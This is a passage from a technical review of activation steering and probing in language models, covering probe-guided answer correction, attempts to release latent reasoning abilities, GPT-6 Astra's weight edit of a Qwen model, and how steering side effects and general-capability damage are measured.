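| Random direction, average of ten | 42.9 |
| Toward "pass" | 38.8 |
| Toward "fail" | 29.8 |

In a second experiment, the model solved 15 of 30 problems without steering, 14 when pushed toward "pass" and 5 when pushed toward "fail". It again solved 15 when the push was limited to parts of the program it had not yet written. With only 30 problems, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but both experiments make a large one unlikely.

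The direction does affect the model, because steering along it does more harm than steering in a random direction. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general verdict on a program doesn't contain the information needed to repair it. One failing program may need a different loop condition and another a different algorithm, and a single vector can't specify which. They also suggest that later computation compensates for the steering.

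### Where steering closed the gap

| Study | What the model had to produce | What steering aimed for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | One listed option | The option chosen by a probe | 25% and 86% of the gap closed on TruthfulQA |
| Ravulapalli and colleagues | One word from the prompt | The word chosen by a probe | Accuracy up 16.8 points on average |
| Wang and colleagues | A tool call or none | The decision made by a probe | F1 up from 0.18 to 0.50 |
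| Huq and colleagues | A refusal or a report of conflict | The required type of response | Partial control, disruptions unmeasured |
| Basu and colleagues | Free-text medical advice | "Flagged" | 19 hazards gained and 4 lost at best |
| Miglani and colleagues | A working program | "Correct" | No reliable gain |

In the clearest successes, the answer is a single choice and a probe supplies a target for each input, so steering only has to make the model give the answer the probe has already selected. Liu's fixed vectors, which aimed at correctness in general, did not raise accuracy on medical exam questions that required long reasoning.

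These studies can't show which of the two features matters more, because they usually occur together. KAPPA's small gains in free text suggest that a target for each question isn't enough when the answer is longer. The triage study also suggests that having the right target isn't enough. All the cases used to count corrections were hazards, so "flagged" was always the right target, but steering still corrected only 24% of the misses. The comparison isn't exact, because Basu and colleagues used a steering vector of fixed length, while Ravulapalli and colleagues scaled theirs to half the activation's length.

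A third difference is which directions the methods steer along. KAPPA reads the right answer from one set of directions but steers along another set, which predicts the model's choice. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) similarly steers along a direction that predicts whether the model will call a tool. It has a separate probe for whether the model recognises that it needs a tool, but uses that probe only as correlational evidence. Steering an answer may often require a direction that predicts what the model is about to do, with the probe for the right answer used to choose which way to steer along it.

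### Using a probe without steering

A probe can flag a likely error for a person to check even if no steering vector corrects it, as Basu and colleagues suggest for triage. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested this use of probes on 16 models. They scored each answer by the probe's confidence and made the score negative if the probe's prediction differed from the model's answer. This score separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.079 higher (95% interval 0.036 to 0.126).

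The probe's advantage over the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are, was only 0.025 and could be noise. In DiffuCoder, the probe's AUROC of 0.842 was also close to the 0.838 that Miglani and colleagues got from entropy. Reading activations is therefore worthwhile only if it beats simpler scores like entropy, which don't require labelled examples.

Probes can also be used to decide when a model should not answer. On the retrieval questions, Huq and colleagues' probes wrongly predicted "answer" for 6–14% of the cases with missing or conflicting evidence. When the researchers kept only the half of cases on which each probe was most confident, the rate fell to an average of 1.3% across 12 models.

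A probe's answer can also go into the prompt. When Ravulapalli and colleagues inserted the probe's decoded pairing just before the question, accuracy rose by an average of 20.5 points across six models. DeepSeek Coder's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 68.7%, although steering had added only 4 points on a similar task. OLMo 2 7B Instruct, which was already 94% accurate, lost 5 points. Inserting a wrong pairing in the same format lowered accuracy, so the content mattered.

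In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect when they repeated the true pairing at regular intervals in a long prompt. Qwen 2.5 3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. Because the researchers supplied the correct answer themselves, the result shows how well the model can use a reminder but doesn't test how well a probe can provide one.

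All of these uses depend on the probe staying accurate as the model changes. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested probes on a model as it underwent reinforcement learning on code. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4% for a probe trained beforehand, but only to 79.2% for probes retrained along the way.

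## Steering a model to use an ability it already has

A single vector for "correct" can't specify which loop condition to fix in a faulty program. But if a model can already check a step and usually doesn't, adding a vector for "check the last step" could help it with many different problems, because the model would do the work specific to each one. This is the strongest case for using steering to release unused abilities. A vector of a few thousand numbers can't contain the solutions to 500 competition problems, so if adding it makes a model solve many more of them, most of the computation must already have been in the model.

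### What would show that steering released an ability

The claim requires three conditions:

1. Without steering, the model rarely shows the ability.
2. The vector is too simple to contain the ability, and no other part of the procedure supplies it.
3. Neither a random vector nor a plain prompt does as well.

The first condition has to hold across ordinary prompts and settings, not only those the experimenter chose. The second covers the method for choosing when to steer and which vector to add. The prompt in the third tests whether steering was needed. If the prompt works as well as steering, the model has the ability, but it was never hard to elicit.

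A score can also rise because the steered answers are longer, fit the grader's format better, or stop repeating themselves before they reach the token limit.

### Switching on reasoning steps in a base model

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into a reasoning model, which writes out its steps before answering, mainly by rewarding it for right answers to problems it attempts itself (reinforcement learning) or by training it to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning (distillation). In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the gain in accuracy from this training by steering the base model.

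They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as "Applying Known Formulas". For each category, they trained a vector that makes the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's next token where the two models disagree. A small network, trained at the same time, sets the steering strength at each token. The combined system, which they call a hybrid, then writes an answer as follows:

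1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activation and picks a category.
4. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activation, and the base model chooses the token.

The reasoning model therefore determines when to steer and which vector to use. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The share of the gap recovered is the hybrid's gain over the base model divided by the reasoning model's gain.

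| Base model and training of its reasoning model | Base (%) | Hybrid (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Gap recovered (%) | Tokens steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 82.7 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 49.7 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1.2 | 12.5 |
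| Qwen 2.5 32B, distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8 | 23.4 |

Across four pairs trained with reinforcement learning and three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap while steering about 5–12% of tokens. For distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11%, although the published results for the four distilled pairs average 8%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, and that distillation also teaches new steps. They acknowledge that their training method may have failed to find good vectors for the distilled pairs.

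In the 1.5B and 32B models, the full procedure recovered about 77% of the gap, averaged over two benchmarks. Random vectors of the same length, used as controls, made the hybrid worse than the base model (−28% and −13%). Choosing the category at random recovered only 20–28%, so most of the gain depends on adding the right vector. Steering at random positions recovered −8% in the 1.5B model and 28% in the 32B model.

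The second condition is harder to establish, because a complete reasoning model runs alongside the base model. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a few vectors at a few positions can't carry enough information to dictate the answers. But a 500-token answer with 6% of its tokens steered has 30 steered positions, and choosing one of 15 categories at each position can convey up to 117 bits. Specifying a whole number from 0 to 999 requires only 10 bits. Nothing suggests that the hybrid transmits answers this way, but the small number of steered tokens doesn't rule it out.

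The timing of the interventions also helps the base model. If the base model is about to write a wrong number where the reasoning model would write the right one, the two disagree and the hybrid intervenes at that token. Part of the recovered gap may therefore come from the reasoning model's ability to detect errors. Using a classifier that reads only the base model's activations to decide when to intervene would remove this help.

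Some of the gain may also come from the way the base models answer. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B scored lower than Qwen 2.5 7B on both MATH-500 and GSM8K. A larger model of the same family is unlikely to be worse at mathematics, so the prompt probably didn't elicit its full ability. Venhoff and colleagues used the same prompt and the same limit of 2,048 tokens with and without steering, and a language model graded the answers, which reduces the effect of formatting. However, none of their four ablations compares steering with a better prompt or with unsteered answers of the same length. The experiment is good evidence that the vectors trigger useful steps in the base model, but it doesn't show how much of the 76% an ordinary prompt could have recovered.

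### A direction that only the tuned model responds to

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) had earlier studied backtracking in Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled version, the pair with almost no recovery in the table. In backtracking, as described in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait".

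They collected the distilled model's reasoning on 300 prompts and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. They then ran the same texts through both models. For each model, they averaged the layer 10 activations from about 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack and subtracted the overall average. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

| Source of the vector | Added to the base model | Added to the distilled model |
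|---|---|---|
| Base model's activations | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |
| Distilled model's activations | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |

A vector derived from the base model's activations induces backtracking in the distilled model but not in the base model. The simplest explanation is that the base model encodes something that comes before backtracking, but its later layers don't convert it into backtracking. Suppose the later layers score the option to backtrack as r·h, where h is the activation and r is (0, 1) in the base model and (1, 1) in the distilled one. Adding (3, 0) to h raises the distilled model's score by 3 and leaves the base model's score unchanged. Steering the base model more strongly wouldn't help, because steering doesn't change r the way training did.

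In such a case the information is present but no later part of the model uses it, so premise 1 holds and premise 2 fails. Steering the base model along the direction would not make it backtrack, even though a probe can find the direction there. This also fits the later failure to recover the distilled model's accuracy by steering the same base model.

The claim that the base model has "no reader" for the direction is a narrow one. The base model may use the direction for something else, and Ward and colleagues suspect that it represents a more abstract concept. They measured backtracking in these tests by counting the words "wait" and "hmm", so a base model that expressed doubt in other words would have scored zero.

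In the distilled model, the vector produced far more backtracking words than random noise, the average activation, a scaled-up copy of the activation, or vectors for two other kinds of reasoning step, though noise also increased the use of "Wait" somewhat. The logit lens showed that the base model's vector doesn't directly make words such as "wait" more likely. But the direction is often present when the model doesn't backtrack and sometimes absent when it does, so it can be only part of the mechanism. The experiment did not measure accuracy, and more backtracking could simply mean longer text.

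### How reasoning length affects accuracy

Longer reasoning can make a model more accurate without giving it any new skill. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a linear probe on a model's activations predicted how many tokens the model would use on a mathematics question before it had written any. The predictions had a correlation above 0.8 with the actual number in several models.

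The researchers then subtracted the mean activation on the easiest questions from the mean activation on harder ones. The resulting vectors for four levels of difficulty pointed in almost the same direction (cosines around 0.99) and were longer for harder questions. Adding their average made the models' reasoning longer, and subtracting it made the reasoning shorter and usually made the answers less accurate. The length of the final answer hardly changed. The vector works at least partly by changing the score of the marker that ends the reasoning.

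| Model | Average accuracy without steering (%) | With steering (%) | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 51.84 | 52.42 | +0.23 | +1.25 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 66.91 | 68.82 | +0.48 | +4.58 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 72.37 | 74.72 | +0.38 | +5.83 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 73.75 | 75.43 | +0.62 | +3.75 |
| QwQ 32B | 64.19 | 64.65 | +0.13 | +1.25 |

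The averages cover three benchmarks, and the largest gains are on AIME, which has only 30 questions. The table compares steering only with no steering, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, average scores rose by up to 2.4 points when the model was steered with a vector built from the difficulty of questions, with no information about which answers were right. Researchers who report a gain of that size from a "reasoning" vector need to check whether the length of the answers explains it.

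Venhoff and colleagues' gains were much larger, at 9 to 21 points on MATH-500 for the pairs trained with reinforcement learning. But Sheng and colleagues steered models that already reason at length, and a base model that answers in a few lines can improve more by writing longer answers. Comparing steered and unsteered answers of equal length, or reporting accuracy at several token limits, would directly test whether length explains the gains.

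### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

Some models have the opposite problem and reason until they run out of tokens. The small open model Qwen 3.5 0.8B tends to repeat itself and never reach an answer when it is in thinking mode, which makes it write out its reasoning. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve this model's mathematics without gradient training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

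The paper presents this as a language model "natively" editing another model's weights. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction with a strength that depends on the current activation. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) also recognises the recipe as ordinary steering. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) points out that Astra had Python and 50 batches of test runs to find the recipe.

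Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the steps. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. The difference between their mean activations gave a "loop" direction u of length 1. Astra then edited 64 neurons in each of two layers, 15 and 19. If neuron j has activation hⱼ and output vector wⱼ, the edit changes wⱼ to

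wⱼ' = wⱼ − 6(u·wⱼ)u

Suppose a neuron's vector has a component of 0.1 along u and the neuron's activation is 2. Before the edit, the neuron adds 0.2 along u, and afterwards it adds 0.2 − 6 × 0.2 = −1.0. When its activation is 0, it adds nothing in either case. The total change at a token is

(sum over edited neurons of −6(u·wⱼ)hⱼ) × u

This has the same form as αv, except that α changes from token to token. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) found that the unedited neurons write 40–56% more along u in looping text than in finished answers, so the edit pushes harder against repetition when the model is looping. Wang and colleagues improved the edit further by training the vector that sets its strength. They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a much more effective direction than Qwen's real outputs.

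The unedited model scored about 9% on practice problems. It scored 12.5% with an edit along a random direction and 55% with Astra's final edit. So the direction matters, but this comparison can't show whether the edit made the model better at math.

### An obstacle removed, and perhaps an ability released

The unedited model already solves about half of these problems with thinking mode off, which is the default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes a rerun in which the unedited model scored between 44.0% and 51.7% at the same token limit, depending on how one counts the answers. The article also reports a replication by Jonathan Coletti that tested all four combinations on MATH-500.

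| | Thinking on (%) | Thinking off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.4 | 45.8 |
| Edited by Astra | 50.2 | 43.6 |

The main reported gain therefore fails the first and third conditions. The model shows the ability under ordinary settings, and turning thinking off does nearly as well as steering. Takehi and colleagues respond that turning thinking off doesn't repair the weights. That is true, but they explain the gain the same way their critics do, saying that the edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out".

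The improvement is useful, but it comes from less repetitive output rather than better reasoning, and the token counts support this explanation. The share of answers that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93.0% to 33.1%, and about 40 more answers in every 100 were right. Two less successful edits, for which Astra had fewer test runs, left 86–87% of answers at the limit and scored 12–14%. On Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, the best edit raised the score from 6.8% to 7.7%, an improvement Astra reported as "not established".

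Syed shows that the repair needs little information. With thinking off, Qwen wrote solutions to training problems, and Syed used the correct ones to train a small number of the model's weights in thinking mode. Much of the change was equivalent to adding the same vector at every token. On 96 test problems, adding three fixed vectors, one in each of the first three layers, raised thinking-mode accuracy from 11.5% to 45.8%. The vectors can't contain the solutions because they are the same for every problem, so the second condition clearly holds. But the unedited model scored 41.0% on the full test with thinking off, so the vectors mainly make thinking mode usable.

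For controls, Syed trained randomly chosen weights in the same way, instead of using random vectors. Training 1,398 random weights gave 16.3%, compared with 42.9% for the same number of weights chosen by their gradients. Training 139,750 random weights, about as many as Astra changed, gave 43.4%. With that many weights, training almost any part of the model could stop the loops.

Better evidence of a released ability comes from combining the two edits. Syed added the larger trained edit, at half strength, to Astra's.

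| Thinking mode, limit of 32,768 tokens | Answers finished (%) | Finished answers that were right (%) | Correct overall (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 67.8 | 76.8 | 52.1 | 21,966 |
| Both edits | 91.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 | 11,523 |

The trained edit alone, at half strength, scored 46.7%. The combination scored higher than either edit alone and used about half as many tokens as Astra's edit, so longer answers can't explain the gain. It also scored higher than the unedited model with thinking off, which reached 44–52%. So the model may be able to solve some problems only by reasoning at length, an ability the loops kept it from using.

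The evidence for those extra 10 to 18 points is weak. The scores with thinking off come from a different experiment. Syed also tried three strengths on the same test problems and highlighted the best, although quarter strength also reached 59.8%. The trained edit changes far more than a steering vector does, and its training data included correct solutions, even if the model had written them all itself. Running the unedited model with thinking off under Syed's protocol, and testing a random edit the same size as Astra's, would show how much of the difference remains.

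## Telling selective effects from damage to general capability

A steering vector can raise the score for its target behaviour by damaging the model. In Liu's medical experiments, steering made the model favour one answer letter, and a model that always answers "C" is right whenever the correct answer is "C". Premise 5, that the model's other abilities survive, therefore also matters when judging whether the intended effect is real.

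### How damage can pass for control

Scores that compare only two answers can miss a collapse in general capability. Raj, for example, measures behaviour by the probability of one answer relative to one alternative, ignoring all other tokens. Suppose that after steering, the intended answer has a probability of 0.002, the alternative has 0.001, and the rest goes to nonsense. The intended answer then scores 67%, although the model would almost never write it.

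Leaving out unusable replies can also hide damage. In a free-text test, Raj compared 288 sets of replies, each with replies steered toward a behaviour, steered away from it and unsteered, but dropped 12 sets because at least one reply never ended. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 8B. The average scores cover only the remaining sets, so they don't reflect this failure.

A disrupted model may also show more of the target behaviour whether it is steered toward or away from that behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 4, Raj's replies averaged 1.86 for hallucination without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. A researcher who tested only the positive direction might have concluded that the vector controls hallucination. Sycophancy did change with the direction of steering, averaging 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up.

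### A vector that makes the model flag everything

Suppose a model reads 100 hazardous and 100 harmless messages, and three different vectors all make it flag more of the hazards.

| | Hazards flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Accuracy (%) | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50 | 16 | 67 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Vector A | 84 | 16 | 84 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Vector B | 84 | 50 | 67 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
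| Vector C | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.0 | −2.6 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory. If H is the share of hazards flagged and F the share of harmless messages flagged, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that d′ is the distance between the evidence for the two groups, and c is the threshold's position relative to their midpoint. When c is positive, the threshold is above the midpoint and the model flags less often. Because z(1) is infinite, the figures for vector C use a standard correction that adds half a case to each count and one case to each total.

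Vector A makes the model better at telling hazards from harmless messages. Vector B only makes it more likely to flag any message, and vector C makes it flag everything. Vector C's accuracy is only 50% here because half the messages are harmless, but it would be 90% if 90% of the messages were hazards. It would be 100% on a test made up only of hazards, like the one Basu and colleagues used to count corrections. Vector C's false-alarm rate F would be 100% on any test that includes harmless messages.

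There is a mathematical reason to expect fixed vectors to behave like B. Suppose the later layers flag a message when the score r·h exceeds a threshold. After steering, the score is

r·(h + αv) = r·h + α(r·v)

The added term is the same for every message, so steering has the same effect as lowering the threshold. It can't change how the messages rank, so it can't change the AUROC of the model's score. A fixed vector can improve discrimination only if later layers respond to it differently for different messages. Methods such as KAPPA avoid this limit by changing the steering for each input.

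If a model's scores already separate the two groups well, lowering the threshold may be enough. But one can usually do that without steering, by flagging every message to which the model assigns a probability of "hazard" above a lower cutoff.

### Steering a model to call more buildings unsafe

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, tested this on 65 buildings photographed after earthquakes. Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, a model that reads both images and text, described the damage and then rated each building green, yellow or red (unsafe). Zhou steered the model with a "fear" vector, the difference between its mean activations for frightening and neutral photographs, excluding images of disasters and damaged buildings.

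| | Unsafe buildings rated red (of 37) | Other buildings rated red (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear vector | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| No steering, lower threshold | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

The model caught 76% of unsafe buildings, up from 27%. A random vector of the same length and a "happiness" vector had no clear effect, and subtracting the fear vector eliminated red ratings. The effect is therefore specific to the direction, as premise 4 requires, but the model didn't become better at telling unsafe buildings from the rest.

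It isn't clear that the model became worse at this either. The unsteered d′ depends heavily on the correction for zero false alarms. With one false alarm and the same correction, it would have been about 1.03, the same as with steering.

For the last row of the table, Zhou lowered the threshold on the unsteered model's probabilities until it also gave 38 red ratings. Based on the published d′ and c, 25 of these were correct, compared with 28 for the fear vector. Steering may therefore have done slightly more than move the threshold, but a difference of three buildings is weak evidence. Steering only while the model described the photographs reproduced 94% of the effect, so most of the effect came through those descriptions.

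Zhou chose the steering strength on a separate task, naming the emotion in a photograph. Zhou rejected a setting if balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the four emotions, fell below 85% of its original value, or if the model gave the target answer more than 80% of the time. At four times the chosen strength, "fear" answers rose from 5% to 60%, but balanced accuracy fell from 61% to 37%. Every "sadness" vector Zhou added made the model answer "sadness" at least 98.6% of the time.

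### Why one strength cannot rank steering methods

At small steering strengths, doubling the strength doubles the intended effect but quadruples the KL divergence on unrelated prompts, which grows with the square of the strength.

This can reverse a comparison between two methods. Suppose that at their usual strengths, method A has an effect of 1.0 and a disturbance of 0.10, while method B has an effect of 0.5 and a disturbance of 0.02. A has twice the effect at these strengths, but doubling B's strength raises its effect to 1.0 and its disturbance to only 0.08, so B can match A's effect with less disturbance. One can compare the methods fairly by plotting effect against side effects at many strengths and checking which method has fewer side effects for the same effect.

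Researchers noticed early that steering is usable only at some strengths. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested features related to social bias, after earlier demonstrations had made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the Golden Gate Bridge by turning up one feature. It found a "sweet spot", a middle range of strengths that changed the model's answers without noticeable loss of ability. However, steering these features also affected kinds of bias other than the intended one.

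In free text, steering does damage in stages as its strength increases. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families as they wrote summaries, using strengths up to five times the difference of means. Above about twice that difference, the models began to invent facts that fitted the vector, such as happy events that weren't in the article. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. Larger models could be steered more strongly before their output degraded.

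The stage at which the model invents facts is more worrying for anyone who wants to steer it toward the truth. A false summary can be fluent and strongly positive, and it would then score perfectly on a test that measures only sentiment and fluency.

### Limiting the loss of ability

Raj set an explicit limit on how much general ability a model could lose from steering. For each model, behaviour and direction of steering, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect that kept the lower confidence bound on accuracy within 1, 3 or 5 points of the unsteered model. Accuracy had to stay within the limit on all three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school science and common sense. Raj then tested these fixed settings on new questions.

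With a budget of 1 point, 32 of the 56 combinations allowed no steering. Of the other 24, 23 changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 of those also stayed within the budget. With a budget of 3 points, 40 of 55 did both, and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did.

The 1-point result may be less bad than it looks. Suppose steering changed whether the model was right on 6% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The true loss would be zero, but the confidence interval for the change in accuracy would still typically extend more than a point below zero. Showing that a loss is smaller than one point takes many more questions than showing that a behaviour changed.

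Steering can also damage abilities that the budget does not measure. With the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points. However, Raj used only 64 of its questions, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 settings. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%, with larger increases under stronger steering.

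### Comparing 23 methods in SteerScope

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, using SteerScope to test 19 ways of steering activations on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. It also tests four baselines, two that use prompts and two that train the model's weights. Each test targeted one of 500 concepts, and a method succeeded if the model's replies to ordinary instructions included that concept.

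Of SteerScope's 15 metrics, one scores how clearly the reply expresses the concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects, one measures how well steering carries over to other languages, and two measure how much the result depends on the training examples. The side effects include the relevance and fluency of the reply, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias and safety. Yang and colleagues combine them as

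composite side effect = average over 11 metrics of (unsteered score − steered score) / (range of the metric)

with the sign reversed where a lower score is better. A value of 0.10 means that the metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their range.

Composite side effects generally rose with the strength of the concept. Among the methods that steer activations, A-PSR had the best scores. It learns to imitate the effect of a prompt and adjusts its strength at each token. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

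No activation-steering method expressed the concept more clearly than the main prompting baseline without causing more side effects. To check whether this result depends on the weighting of the 11 metrics, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. In over 99.8% of draws for each model, no steering method did better than the prompt on both clarity and side effects. When they drew weights that concentrated on a few metrics, the share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

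Prompting was unbeaten in this comparison, but it wasn't better at everything. A-PSR reached levels of concept expression that the prompt didn't, and some methods did better than the prompt on individual abilities. The comparison also applied most methods at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% of the way through the larger one, so some might do better at other layers.

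SteerScope's task also limits what its result shows about encoded information. Prompting suits the task because a person can ask a model to mention a concept. It is less suited to correcting mistakes, because an instruction to be right doesn't identify the right answer, as steering toward a probe's answer does. SteerScope is strong evidence that steering topic or style damages general capability, but weaker evidence about steering to correct mistakes.

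### Knowledge, mathematics and unfamiliar prompts

SteerScope tests knowledge with MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, mathematics with MATH, and instruction following with IFEval, which uses a program to check requirements such as a reply's length. The methods rank differently on these metrics, so a method that protects one ability may damage another. The mathematics test uses only the easiest level of problems, so it could miss damage to longer reasoning.

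In the smaller model, some weak pushes had the side effect of raising accuracy on MMLU, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This suggests that the concept interacts with the ability being tested, since general disruption wouldn't depend on the sign of the push in this way.

Yang and colleagues also built vectors from shuffled labels and tested every method on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish after training it in English. The table shows changes in the larger model relative to no steering, with the English result first in each pair and the average for the other four languages second. Scores range from 0 to 2.

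| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.08, 1.08 | 0.04, 0.08 | 0.04, 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41, 1.42 | 0.20, 0.27 | 0.10, 0.05 |
| HyperSteer (a network writes the vector) | 1.25, 1.32 | 0.44, 0.82 | 0.09, 0.20 |
| Difference of means | 0.46, 0.54 | 0.38, 0.67 | 0.14, 0.20 |
| Spherical Steering (a rotation) | 0.03, 0.04 | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.07, 0.05 |
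| Shuffled labels | 0.03, 0.04 | 0.02, 0.05 | 0.03, 0.02 |

Steering with vectors computed from shuffled labels hardly made the model express the concept, so the effect of the difference-of-means vector depends on the labels. The shuffled vectors also did little damage, but this doesn't establish that the damage from the difference-of-means vector is specific to the concept, because each method ran at its own best strength and the shuffled vectors may have pushed the model less.

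On unfamiliar prompts, the steered concept usually held up better than the reply's relevance and fluency. Steering with the difference of means expressed the concept slightly more in the other languages than in English, but it reduced relevance nearly twice as much. In the smaller model, relevance fell more in the other languages for 11 of the 13 methods with a clear effect in English, and fluency fell more for 9. A researcher who checks only whether the steered behaviour appears on new inputs would miss this damage. SteerScope combines concept, relevance and fluency into one score for each method, and for the difference of means in the smaller model, only 46% of the gain in that score carried over.

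### Changes in other behaviours

A model can keep its reasoning ability while its other behaviours change. In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with five methods that need no gradient training. They targeted bias, hallucination and refusal separately, each time measuring changes in the other two and in ten further behaviours.

The changes were usually small on reasoning tests and on TruthfulQA, which earlier studies had used to look for side effects. They were larger for social behaviours such as sycophancy and the tendency to claim human traits. Erasing the difference of means had the largest intended effects but also the most unintended ones. Steering can also make a model refuse too much or too little, so tests for side effects should cover safety even when the steering target is unrelated to it.

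The number of side effects a study finds depends on how many behaviours it measures. Braun and colleagues checked topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity in their summaries, and found only one clear side effect, a change in sentiment when they steered toxicity. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found widespread side effects, which were often asymmetric. For example, steering toward A could increase B, while steering toward B reduced A.

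These effects have to be measured, because comparing the vectors predicts them poorly. In that study, the similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of the effect that steering one behaviour had on the other. Raj found a rank correlation of 0.29 between the cosine of two vectors and the effect of one on the other's behaviour. Ignoring the signs, the correlation was only 0.04, so a cosine gives some idea of whether steering will increase or decrease the other behaviour, but almost no idea of how much.

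The most informative control prompts often resemble the target prompts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) steered models with a concept and asked whether they detected an injected thought. A model that merely said "yes" more often would seem to succeed, so the study also asked unrelated factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Steering caused no general shift toward "yes" on these questions, but it made "yes" much more common on absurd questions that resembled the original one. Tests of a hazard vector should therefore include harmless messages that resemble emergencies, such as a question about a mild side effect of a dangerous drug, as well as questions about geography.

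### Remedies and how far they help

Conditional steering adds the vector only when the activation resembles those for the target task. In SteeringControl, Siu and colleagues found that this gave most of the best trade-offs. Other behaviours changed much less than when the vector was always added, and the intended effects were only slightly weaker. But the other behaviours were tested on different datasets with different formats, so the condition may only have had to detect the format. Conditional steering also can't prevent damage on inputs where the vector is added.

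Braun and colleagues instead left out the vector at any token where the activation already lay beyond the average positive example. This reduced the damage to summaries but also weakened control, so some of the benefit may have come from steering less. A comparison with weaker steering at every token would show how much.

A researcher can train a vector to change the target behaviour while penalising KL divergence on unrelated prompts. If ∇s is again the gradient of the target score and F is the sensitivity matrix for the unrelated prompts, then for small pushes, the vector that changes the target score most for a given disturbance to those prompts points along F⁻¹∇s.

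Suppose ∇s = (1, 1), and a push along the second coordinate causes nine times the KL divergence of an equal push along the first. The penalty changes the vector from (1, 1) to (1, 0.11). The effect divided by the square root of vᵀFv rises from 0.63 to 1.05, so the new vector has 67% more effect for the same disturbance.

The gain depends on which unrelated prompts the researcher includes. Performance on GSM8K fell under Raj's budget, which suggests that protecting some abilities can leave others unprotected. A simpler version discards any vector that changes the model's outputs on general instructions too much, as measured by KL divergence. In SteeringControl, leaving out this check often made steering slightly more effective but changed other behaviours more.

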